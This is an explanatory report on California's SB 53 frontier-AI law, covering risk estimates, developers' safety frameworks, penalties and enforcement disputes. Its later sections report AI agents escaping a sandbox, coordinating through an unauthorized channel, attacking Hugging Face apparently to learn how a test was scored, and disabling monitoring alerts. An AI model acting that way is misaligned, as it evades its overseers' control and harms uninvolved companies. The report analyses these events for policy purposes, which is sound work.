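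*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked a larger group, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters, about human-caused epidemics that kill 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The experts didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), later testing found that it already had. They were therefore badly wrong about AI progress, though this doesn't show whether they were right about the resulting risk. Righetti drew on the same survey, so the two estimates aren't independent.

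Neither estimate uses California's floor. One starts at 10,000 deaths and the other at 100,000, so both leave out attacks that kill a few hundred people. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (Kim and Potluri, 2025) proposes a score for novices' attacks that is meant to resemble expected casualties per incident. The score could include smaller attacks, but an average doesn't show what share of incidents cause more than 50 casualties. An average of 50 could mean that each incident harms about 50 people, or that one in a hundred harms 5,000 and the rest harm nobody.

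Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a common threshold for biological risk from expected harm and concluded that the evidence was too limited to support a number. Righetti's estimate can still inform a decision, even if its range is too wide for a rule that every company has to follow.

### Estimates for cyberattacks

Cyberattacks happen far more often than biological attacks, so modelers have more data on them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of attacks ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model combines the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack.

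To link these quantities to AI capabilities, the team showed nine cybersecurity experts tasks of increasing difficulty from two hacking benchmarks. For each task, the experts estimated how attacks would change if AI could complete it. They discussed their answers and estimated again. This took so much work that the experts covered only one of the nine models, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For the rest, the team used a language model to simulate five different experts.

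AI increased the total risk in seven of the nine models. None of the four quantities was consistently the main cause of the increase, so a test that measures only the chance of success could miss much of the effect. In the ransomware model, the human experts expected a much larger increase than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The human experts also disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One human expert's estimate with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline.

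Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that experts could see precisely where they disagree, which is harder with words like "significant". The results are also out of date, because they describe AI as of October 2025, and much stronger hacking models, such as OpenAI's Astra, have appeared since.

These estimates are hard to convert into California's terms because they give the expected damage per year, whereas SB 53's threshold is more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. A thousand ransomware attacks that cost $2 million each would add up to twice that amount without meeting the definition. Anterola and colleagues face the same problem with their baseline, an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. They note that it includes spending on defense and adds up many incidents,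 so they use it only as a rough guide. Their other inputs, including the chances of success, are their own illustrative assumptions. Humans also direct most of the attacks in both papers, so SB 53 probably wouldn't cover them.

### The objection that nobody can predict attackers

Attack rates are harder to estimate than the failure rate of a valve, which engineers can calculate from thousands of similar valves, because terrorists choose their weapons, copy one another and react to defenses. Righetti reports that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. Past threat levels are also uncertain. Public records show about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years, but some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend such attacks. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations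 for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that the lack of reliable estimates for such rare events may be why developers rely so heavily on uplift studies for weapons risks.

Companies also have a reason to prefer low estimates. If a developer halves each of the three terms in the formula, the result falls to one eighth, though each change might look defensible by itself. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies have different assessors judge each step without estimating the total.

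Their main reply to the objection is that a company already accepts some level of risk whenever it releases a model, whether or not anyone writes the number down. Until the methods improve, they want estimates to inform decisions but not determine them. Progress has been slow. In September 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* still described the thresholds for intolerable AI risks as largely qualitative or based on capabilities.

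One alternative is to describe the risk in words. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) uses the probability scale of British intelligence assessments and judges it "likely or probable" that more conflicts outside the great powers would increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism. This avoids false precision, but the phrase can't go into the formula because it gives only the likelihood of an increase, not its size.

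Running the calculation backward, from an acceptable risk to a number of attempts, is more useful. In the invented example, the model adds 0.36 percentage points to the chance that a novice's attempt harms more than 50 people. Suppose a regulator would accept one added event of that size in a thousand years. The model would exceed that limit if novices made more than about one attempt every three and a half years. An intelligence agency that couldn't say whether there were two attempts a year or twenty could still be confident that there was more than one every three and a half years.

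The objection is therefore strongest when the limit falls inside the range of plausible estimates. If the whole range lies above the limit, more precision about attackers wouldn't change the decision.

### How much probability is too much?

SB 53 attaches no probability to "foreseeable and material", so the calculation has no legal stopping point.

Some other industries have numerical limits, though these differ widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. British regulators considered a yearly chance of one in 10,000 unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances. The Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels was one in a billion.

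Righetti estimates that the new AI capabilities raise the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people by about one percentage point, with a range from 0.1 to 10 points. Even the low end, one in 1,000, is ten times the British limit. By this standard, an AI system with those capabilities and no safeguards would be unacceptable anywhere in the range.

But the comparison is rough. The limits apply to particular hazards, such as a tunnel, while the estimate covers attackers worldwide. Society might also accept more risk from a technology that brings larger benefits. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need its own cost-benefit analysis for this reason, and they consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

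California initially leaves developers to decide whether a risk is material. A company could honestly calculate that its model would add one event with more than 50 casualties every 22 years and still have to make that decision. Two companies could reach this figure and disagree about whether the risk was material, and SB 53 has no numerical threshold that would settle the disagreement.

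## How the law binds developers to thresholds they write themselves

SB 53 connects its harm definition to companies' capability thresholds in a single clause, section 22757.12(a)(2). Each large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it defines and assesses its thresholds for whether a model's capabilities "could pose a catastrophic risk". The state defines the harm as more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, and the company decides which capabilities might lead to it. The state can seek a penalty if the company doesn't follow its published framework.

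The clause sets very few requirements for the thresholds themselves. The framework has to describe how the company "approaches" them, which is a weaker duty than having good ones. A company may use several tiers, as most large developers already did, but it doesn't have to specify an actor, a unit of measurement or a safety margin. The words "could pose" make the clause more cautious, since a capability can matter even if a catastrophe is unlikely.

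Lawmakers considered requiring developers to disclose when a model exceeded a capability threshold, according to a 2025 California State Assembly analysis of committee amendments. The final law requires developers to summarize each assessment and its results, but not to announce separately that a model has crossed a threshold. The summary would usually make this clear, but a company with vague thresholds could publish test scores and leave readers to guess whether the model had crossed one.

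In November 2026, *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, still listed the level of detail in these frameworks as one of the design choices California had to make.

### The duties, from framework to compliance

The framework must cover ten topics, including thresholds, the protections that follow from a threshold assessment, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

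A developer doesn't need anyone's approval to change its thresholds. On a literal reading of the act, it could find that a model was about to cross a threshold, raise the threshold, release the model the same day and publish an explanation four weeks later. The explanation couldn't be materially misleading, but the act doesn't require it to be persuasive.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far any outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took under the framework. Developers can put all of this in a system card.

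These reports are public, whereas the EU's AI Act requires similar disclosures to go directly to regulators (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). California lets developers redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

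Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office must limit access to staff who need the information, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the summaries agree with what a developer says publicly about a model.

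The act also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. Large developers must comply with their frameworks, too. That requirement is the biggest change from the voluntary system, in which a company that broke its own policy risked little more than bad publicity.

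### Penalties and honest mistakes

A large developer faces a civil penalty if it fails to publish or send a compliant document, report a critical safety incident, or comply with its own framework, or if it makes a prohibited statement. The penalty depends on the violation's severity and can't exceed $1 million per violation. Only California's Attorney General can seek it. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that private parties can't sue over these duties, although whistleblowers can sue over retaliation.

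The act doesn't explain how to count violations. If a company left out a promised safeguard on two models for 90 days, it might have committed one violation, two, or 180. The count matters because a single $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, which by definition exceeds $500 million.

The act requires smaller developers to publish basic transparency reports, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty section in AGORA's copy mentions only large frontier developers.

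The act has an exception for statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a company announces that it ran every test its framework requires, but it relied on an internal log that was wrong, and one test was never run. The exception would probably protect the announcement, but it wouldn't excuse the missing test, because the duty to comply with the framework has no equivalent exception. An honest mistake might well lead to a smaller penalty, though.

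### Can a threshold be too high?

A company's framework could call for added protections only when a model could help someone kill 10,000 people. That is almost 200 times the threshold in SB 53, so a model could pose a catastrophic risk under the law long before the company added any protections.

The best argument that this framework breaks the law is that its thresholds must identify capabilities that could pose a "catastrophic risk", as the act defines that term. A threshold that excludes every attack with fewer than 10,000 deaths doesn't identify those capabilities. The act also defines a framework as a set of protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", penalizes failure to publish a "compliant" document, and requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes.

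The company would reply that it has described its approach, which is all the clause requires. The act contains no standard for an adequate threshold and gives no agency the power to approve or reject one. The legislature said it intended "to create more transparency", and a framework that openly sets its threshold at 10,000 deaths is transparent.

I would not expect a court to accept that reply if the framework addressed nothing but disasters on that scale.

 

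Such a document would leave out most of the risks the act covers. The case against the company would be much weaker if it adopted the statutory definition but chose a capability threshold that proved too high. The Attorney General would first have to estimate the number of deaths that threshold corresponds to, and any such estimate would be disputed. The company could produce its own estimates, and the act has no rule for choosing between them.

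The ban on misleading statements may be more useful here. The state could argue that a company had misled the public if it announced that a model below its threshold posed no catastrophic risk while its own biologists were warning of attacks with hundreds of casualties. The state wouldn't have to prove that the threshold was too high.

### One document or two

Anthropic keeps its legal and voluntary commitments in separate documents. On December 19, 2025, it became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework has capability tiers for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, and sabotage and loss of control. Anthropic said the framework would cover SB 53 and other legal requirements, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and might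 go beyond the law or differ from it.

Anthropic's compliance framework covers more kinds of risk than its current voluntary policy, which has no threshold specifically for cyberattacks and none for nuclear or radiological weapons. Outsiders have studied the voluntary policy more closely, but Anthropic has designated the compliance framework for SB 53. If Anthropic broke a promise that appeared only in the voluntary policy, the Attorney General couldn't penalize it for failing to comply with the compliance framework. The May 2026 change to Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons would have triggered the 30-day publication rule only if Anthropic also changed the compliance framework.

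Despite the separation, the law still applies in part to the voluntary policy. It bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them, including in a voluntary risk report.

OpenAI also has two documents, the Preparedness Framework and the newer Frontier Governance Framework. It published the newer one on May 28, 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal obligations. The new document is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code.

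OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* restates California's harm figures slightly inaccurately. It refers to "greater than 50 fatalities", while the statute counts both deaths and serious injuries. An attack that killed 20 people and seriously injured 200 would meet the statute's figure but not OpenAI's paraphrase. This is probably loose drafting, since OpenAI also says the document covers catastrophic risks as the act defines them.

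The new document's thresholds come mostly from the older framework. In the CBRN category, Tier 2 repeats the High threshold for helping novices almost word for word. OpenAI wrote that threshold with thousands of deaths in mind. The new document pairs it with a figure of 50 people, without a calculation to show that it suits the lower figure. It might, because a novice who can make a known nerve agent could harm 51 people or 5,000.

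The fit is worse for models that help experts. Tier 1, the lowest, includes models that provide "minor uplift" or lower barriers to experts. The model from the earlier example, which helps only trained microbiologists, would probably stay in Tier 1, even though it could pose a catastrophic risk on one reading of SB 53.

OpenAI made a few changes for regulators. Tier 2 for cyberattacks now specifies "small organizations" as an actor, which the older threshold doesn't mention. The definition of loss of control combines the Code's wording about humans who can't direct or shut down a model with SB 53's list of murder, assault, extortion and theft. But for harmful manipulation, OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and lists no tiers, although the Code requires tiers for all four of its specified risks. The full framework that OpenAI gives the AI Office may contain more than this public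 summary.

Google DeepMind and xAI each published a framework before Newsom signed SB 53. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which compares companies' policies with the EU Code, dates xAI's framework to August 20, 2025, and Google DeepMind's to September 22, a week before the signing. The two frameworks relate quite differently to the law's harm figures.

| Developer | Documents | Scale of harm |
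|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A voluntary policy and, since December 2025, a separate compliance framework | The voluntary policy defines catastrophic risk without figures |
| OpenAI | A voluntary framework and, since May 2026, a separate compliance framework for California and the EU | Thousands of deaths in the voluntary framework; 50 deaths or $1 billion in the compliance framework |
| Google DeepMind | One framework in September 2025 | "Severe scale", with no figure |
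| xAI | One framework in August 2025 | Figures close to those in the state laws |

A company can try to satisfy both legal systems with one text. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for this and marks which passages come from the EU Code and which from SB 53. METR doesn't present the template as a recommendation, and it doesn't guarantee that the template complies with either.

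One threshold in the August 2025 version of the template is much easier for outsiders to test than most companies' wording. A model reaches it if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Whether a model "removes existing bottlenecks", the phrase in OpenAI's framework, is far more open to dispute. A precise threshold also makes it easier to prove that a company has broken its commitment, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer vaguer wording.

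### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

About five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI's wording led to a dispute. On February 5, 2026, the company announced GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first release it treated as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking the new law. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, described the case as a possible first test of the statute.

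According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold, but couldn't rule it out because the model passed the company's preset marks on all three hacking benchmarks. On one, a set of simulated networks, the model completed 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.

The Midas Project alleged that a High rating required OpenAI to have safeguards against misalignment, in case the model itself deceived people or sabotaged safety work, and that the company didn't appear to have put them in place. The complaint wasn't about OpenAI's existing safeguards against malicious users.

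The disputed passage is a table in the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published in April 2025. For models with High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column includes protections "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" and contains no other condition. The column beside it describes two risks. Criminals could carry out more attacks, and a model might bypass the company's sandboxes and monitoring. OpenAI describes the second risk as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it defines as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction.

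OpenAI argued that the condition in the risk column also limits the safeguards column. On this reading, a model needs misalignment safeguards only if it has both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy, and GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the autonomy. The company acknowledged in the system card that its wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in future versions. A spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53.

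The critics didn't accept that the wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote after reading the documents that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It also argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

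The framework gives OpenAI's reading some support. The column heading calls the safeguards "risk-specific", so it makes sense to require them only where the matching risk exists. The framework's separate entry on long-range autonomy also calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has High capability in any tracked area, which suggests that OpenAI considered the two abilities together.

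But another table in the framework supports the critics' reading. It lists arguments OpenAI could make to show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient, and the first is that the model cannot act autonomously. This suggests that OpenAI was supposed to demonstrate a lack of autonomy in a safeguards report, not use it as a reason to skip the report. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 post by an outside reader on the forum LessWrong, had given roughly the same interpretation as the critics. It listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cybersecurity capability, but added the word "probably".

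On balance, the critics have the better reading of the words, though OpenAI's is not absurd.

The evidence about autonomy was mixed. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgment. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the model kept making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the multistage attack scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it.

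OpenAI assumed the model had High hacking capability because it couldn't rule that out, but when it couldn't measure autonomy reliably, it concluded that the model didn't have enough to require the safeguards. The company monitored internal use of its coding models, but it acknowledged that this monitoring happened after the fact and wouldn't have been adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal deployment. So if the framework did require such safeguards, OpenAI would have struggled to show that it had complied.

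To win a case, the Attorney General would have to show that SB 53 bound OpenAI to its framework, that the framework required the safeguards, and that OpenAI hadn't provided them. The Attorney General wouldn't have to show that GPT-5.3-Codex could contribute to 50 casualties. Nolan reported that OpenAI disputed what the framework meant, but not that it was binding. The good-faith exception could protect OpenAI's statement that it had complied if its reading was reasonable, but the exception wouldn't settle whether OpenAI had followed the framework.

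The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, but over a later incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was still applying the April 2025 framework in September 2026, seven months after promising to clarify the wording.

The same complaint would be much harder to bring against the compliance framework that OpenAI published in May. Its cybersecurity tiers describe what a model can do but aren't tied to particular safeguards, and the company promises only "appropriate" mitigations. A critic would have to show that the mitigations were inappropriate, not just that a promised safeguard was missing.

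Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company can adopt almost any plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and tells the truth about it. The law therefore gives companies an incentive to promise less. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment of Anthropic's 2026 policy, defends a form of promising less, arguing that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. That is reasonable for a voluntary policy, but if every developer removed such commitments from the framework the law requires, the Attorney General would have very little to enforce.

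### What the European Commission can enforce

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which require providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks regardless of what they commit to in their own frameworks. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce a serious risk, and restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal from the EU market.

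Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, gives the Commission misleading information, refuses access for an evaluation, or ignores a required measure. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million. California would have to prove roughly 300 violations, each deserving the maximum penalty, to reach a similar amount.

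The Code of Practice isn't law, so the Commission can fine a signatory only for breaching the Act, not simply for breaking the Code. A signatory can still use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, and the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. A signatory that ignored its own capability tiers would lose much of the benefit of signing and would have to show in some other way that it had controlled the risk.

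A company that hasn't signed, such as Meta, faces the same maximum fine and has to defend its own methods without the Code's help.

The Code also makes it easier for a regulator to challenge a weak threshold. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must set "clear and measurable thresholds" for acceptable risk and explain how these guide their decisions. The framework as a whole must be "state-of-the-art", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. SB 53 requires a company only to describe how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices.

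If the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex had arisen under the EU rules, the AI Office could have asked whether OpenAI had adequately controlled the risk of misalignment, even if OpenAI proved that its framework didn't require the safeguards. But the Office's task would have been harder in one respect, because it would have had to judge the risk itself, while California could rely on what the company had written.

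### OpenAI's request to use the EU Code in California

Seven weeks before SB 53 became law, OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state law if it had signed the EU Code or made a safety agreement with a US federal agency. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, made the proposal in a letter to Governor Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). He argued that this would avoid duplication, and that federal bodies, unlike a state, could carry out tests involving sensitive information and national security expertise.

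The argument about testing is good, since California cannot run classified weapons evaluations. But under Lehane's proposal, signing the Code would have counted as proof of compliance. A company could have signed the Code and then neglected it, and California would have had no framework of its own to enforce while it waited for the EU to act.

SB 53 contains a much narrower alternative, which covers incident reporting but not the framework, the transparency reports or the ban on misleading statements. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose rules for reporting critical safety incidents are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rules, and California will treat it as compliant to the extent that it does. Failing to follow them violates SB 53. The EU Code can't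 qualify because it isn't federal.

A federal agreement could still affect the other duties, because SB 53 doesn't apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If an agreement with CAISI prohibited the developer from publishing certain test results, it might override part of the duty to disclose them, but simply having an agreement wouldn't.

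OpenAI wrote one compliance document for both California and the EU, which gave it some of the convenience it wanted. It later asked California to strengthen SB 53, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

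## The Hugging Face break-in as a test of both definitions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. No deaths or injuries were reported. California's SB 53 treats this kind of behavior as one of the ways a catastrophe could begin, but the state concluded that the event didn't meet the law's reporting threshold. Thresholds for helping malicious people didn't apply either, because no human attacker directed the agents.

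### What happened

OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack. According to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, OpenAI's researchers had turned off the filters that normally block high-risk requests and confined the agents to a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access. The agents ran on at least two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased one. They had a hacking task to complete inside the sandbox, but nobody had told them to leave it or attack another company.

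Arnold and Llerena, writing soon after the event, thought the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. METR reported in August that the main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test. It also found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated through an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

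Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its own agents were responsible. The California Attorney General's Office says in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack lasted roughly two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

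### Did OpenAI have to tell California?

New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force, so only California's reporting duty could apply. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the break-in didn't fit three of the four kinds of critical safety incident, because those three require actual harm of a sort nobody had reported.

| Kind of incident | The Hugging Face break-in | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
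| Unauthorized access to model weights that leads to death or injury | No reported death or injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No reported casualties and limited financial damage | No |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported death or injury | No |
| Deception of the developer that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Unclear on both points | Arguable |

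The break-in fits two of SB 53's three pathways to catastrophe, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. It fell short of a catastrophe under the law only because it did too little damage.

The injury requirement for loss of control affects many incidents besides this one. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had a duty to report each incident as it happened only if it injured someone or involved the kind of deception the law covers. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 also covered a loss of control that damaged property, and that wording would have given the state a much stronger argument in the Hugging Face case.

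That leaves deception, which offers the best argument that OpenAI was required to report the break-in. OpenAI had tried to cut the agents off from the internet, but they found a way around this and coordinated through a channel it hadn't approved. An agent that is supposed to be working alone in a sandbox, but is really planning an attack with hundreds of others, arguably gives its developer a false picture of what it is doing. The exception for tests wouldn't help OpenAI much, because it covers only tests designed to provoke the deception, and this one was designed to measure hacking on set tasks.

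The argument about risk is also fairly strong. SB 53 lists autonomous cyberattacks as one way a catastrophe could happen, and these agents carried one out against a real company that had nothing to do with the test. OpenAI didn't notice until the company contacted it. The agents could have chosen a target where the damage would have been far greater.

The best argument against reporting is that an escape doesn't necessarily involve deception. Arnold and Llerena suggest that the agents may simply have used every available means to solve their task, and note that the public accounts at the time didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They consider the requirement of increased risk the hardest to satisfy. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes its actions potentially more dangerous, and an incident with little financial damage and no injuries falls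 far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

OpenAI could also argue that an escape from a weak sandbox is poor evidence that a model has become more dangerous. The state's complaint gives this argument some support by calling the testing environment "flawed and exploitable". But SB 53 counts risks that arise from how a company develops and uses its models, so poor containment can increase the risk as much as a more capable model can.

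The risk requirement looks easier to meet than Arnold and Llerena suggest, because this category of incident does not require harm. Deception is the weaker part of the case, because without evidence that the agents hid their actions or gave false accounts of them, a court could reasonably decide that they had escaped without deceiving anyone.

A later disclosure is closer to the statute's wording. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If agents did this outside a test designed to provoke it, they would have literally undermined their developer's monitoring. The state would still have to show deception and a material increase in catastrophic risk.

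### What OpenAI and the state said about reporting

OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the incident, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. That doesn't establish whether OpenAI filed a report under SB 53 or thought it had to. If the duty applied, the 15-day reporting period would have ended no later than August 5, counting from OpenAI's public statement.

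State officials took a clearer position, saying that the hack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED in July that he still thought it was strong but that the work wasn't finished. By September, according to Pho, he was arguing that Governor Newsom should have accepted the earlier bill, SB 1047.

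KQED gave a different reason for the gap, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. That description is too broad, because the exclusion applies only to the deception category, and only when the developer designed the test to elicit the deceptive behavior. If an agent escaped from an ordinary hacking test and injured someone, the developer would have to report it.

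The state might not have learned much from a report anyway. Arnold and Llerena point out that existing laws require little more than the date of an incident and a brief summary. They list what outsiders would need to know to judge how worrying the break-in was, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, what prompts and incentives the agents had, and whether OpenAI had seen similar behavior before. Some of those facts would also help decide whether the agents had deceived anyone, so a developer may have to investigate an incident thoroughly before it can tell whether it has to report it.

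SB 53's duty to assess the risks of internal use applies whether or not an incident has occurred. A program that tests hacking agents with their filters off could pose a foreseeable risk of $1 billion in damage even if no single escape has caused close to that much. OpenAI's confidential summaries for the state might show whether the company had considered this risk before July.

### Why thresholds about helping an attacker don't fit

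The models gave no one uplift in July, because the only people involved were OpenAI's researchers, who didn't want to attack Hugging Face and gained no ability to do so. Even if a controlled trial had found that the same models gave novice hackers no uplift, the agents might still have escaped.

OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds fit the event better because they describe what a model can do, regardless of who starts the attack. Under the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, which still applied in July 2026, a model reaches the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to hacking on a larger scale. One way to qualify is to automate a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target, which is much like what the agents did to Hugging Face.

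But OpenAI already knew that its models were good at hacking. In July, the models used that ability against a company that nobody had asked them to attack. A capability threshold can show that such an attack is possible, but the likelihood of an attack also depends on how the model behaves, what it can access and how closely people watch it.

The framework did partly address those conditions in its passage on misalignment safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment". That passage had caused the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI argued that a model needed the safeguards only if it also had long-range autonomy. OpenAI's own example of such autonomy was carrying out a complete cyberattack.

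The break-in is strong evidence, on OpenAI's own reading, that the safeguards should have been in place, because the agents sustained an attack for two and a half days without a person directing it. OpenAI could reply that it learned this only afterward, and it had admitted in February that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. It could also argue that a test is not a "deployment", although a test with more than a thousand agents is large-scale.

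OpenAI's strictest rules, for models at the Critical level, didn't apply yet. The company didn't determine that a model might have reached that level until August 7, about two weeks after it acknowledged the break-in.

The Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's official framework under SB 53, probably matters more for a penalty under that law. Its definition of loss of control fits the break-in fairly well, but the state would have to show that OpenAI's measures against cyber risks weren't "appropriate". The state would have some good evidence, since the victim discovered the attack before OpenAI did.

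In September, the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had complained about GPT-5.3-Codex, made another accusation about OpenAI's framework. It alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If this is right, OpenAI could be penalized for not publishing a document about loss of control, even though it apparently had no duty to report an actual loss of control two months earlier.

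Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI is also more relevant than a threshold about human attackers, though the attack on Hugging Face probably wouldn't be grave enough to meet it alone. Agents that took control of the systems where a company trains and tests its models would come closer to meeting it. California alleges that OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company.

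### California's lawsuit

The attack on OpenAI's own systems is part of a suit that California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. Earlier, on August 3, a coalition of 15 states demanded more transparency from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). California then opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on the company at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

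The complaint names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, its for-profit company, as defendants. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively, removed their protections for testing, and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The complaint also describes attacks on other targets, including code databases, informational websites and foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information.

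Neither the caption nor the introduction of the complaint cites SB 53. The caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code that lets public officials act against a public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a breach of another statute can count as an unlawful practice. SB 53 could therefore still enter the case indirectly, but the state can bring its claims without it.

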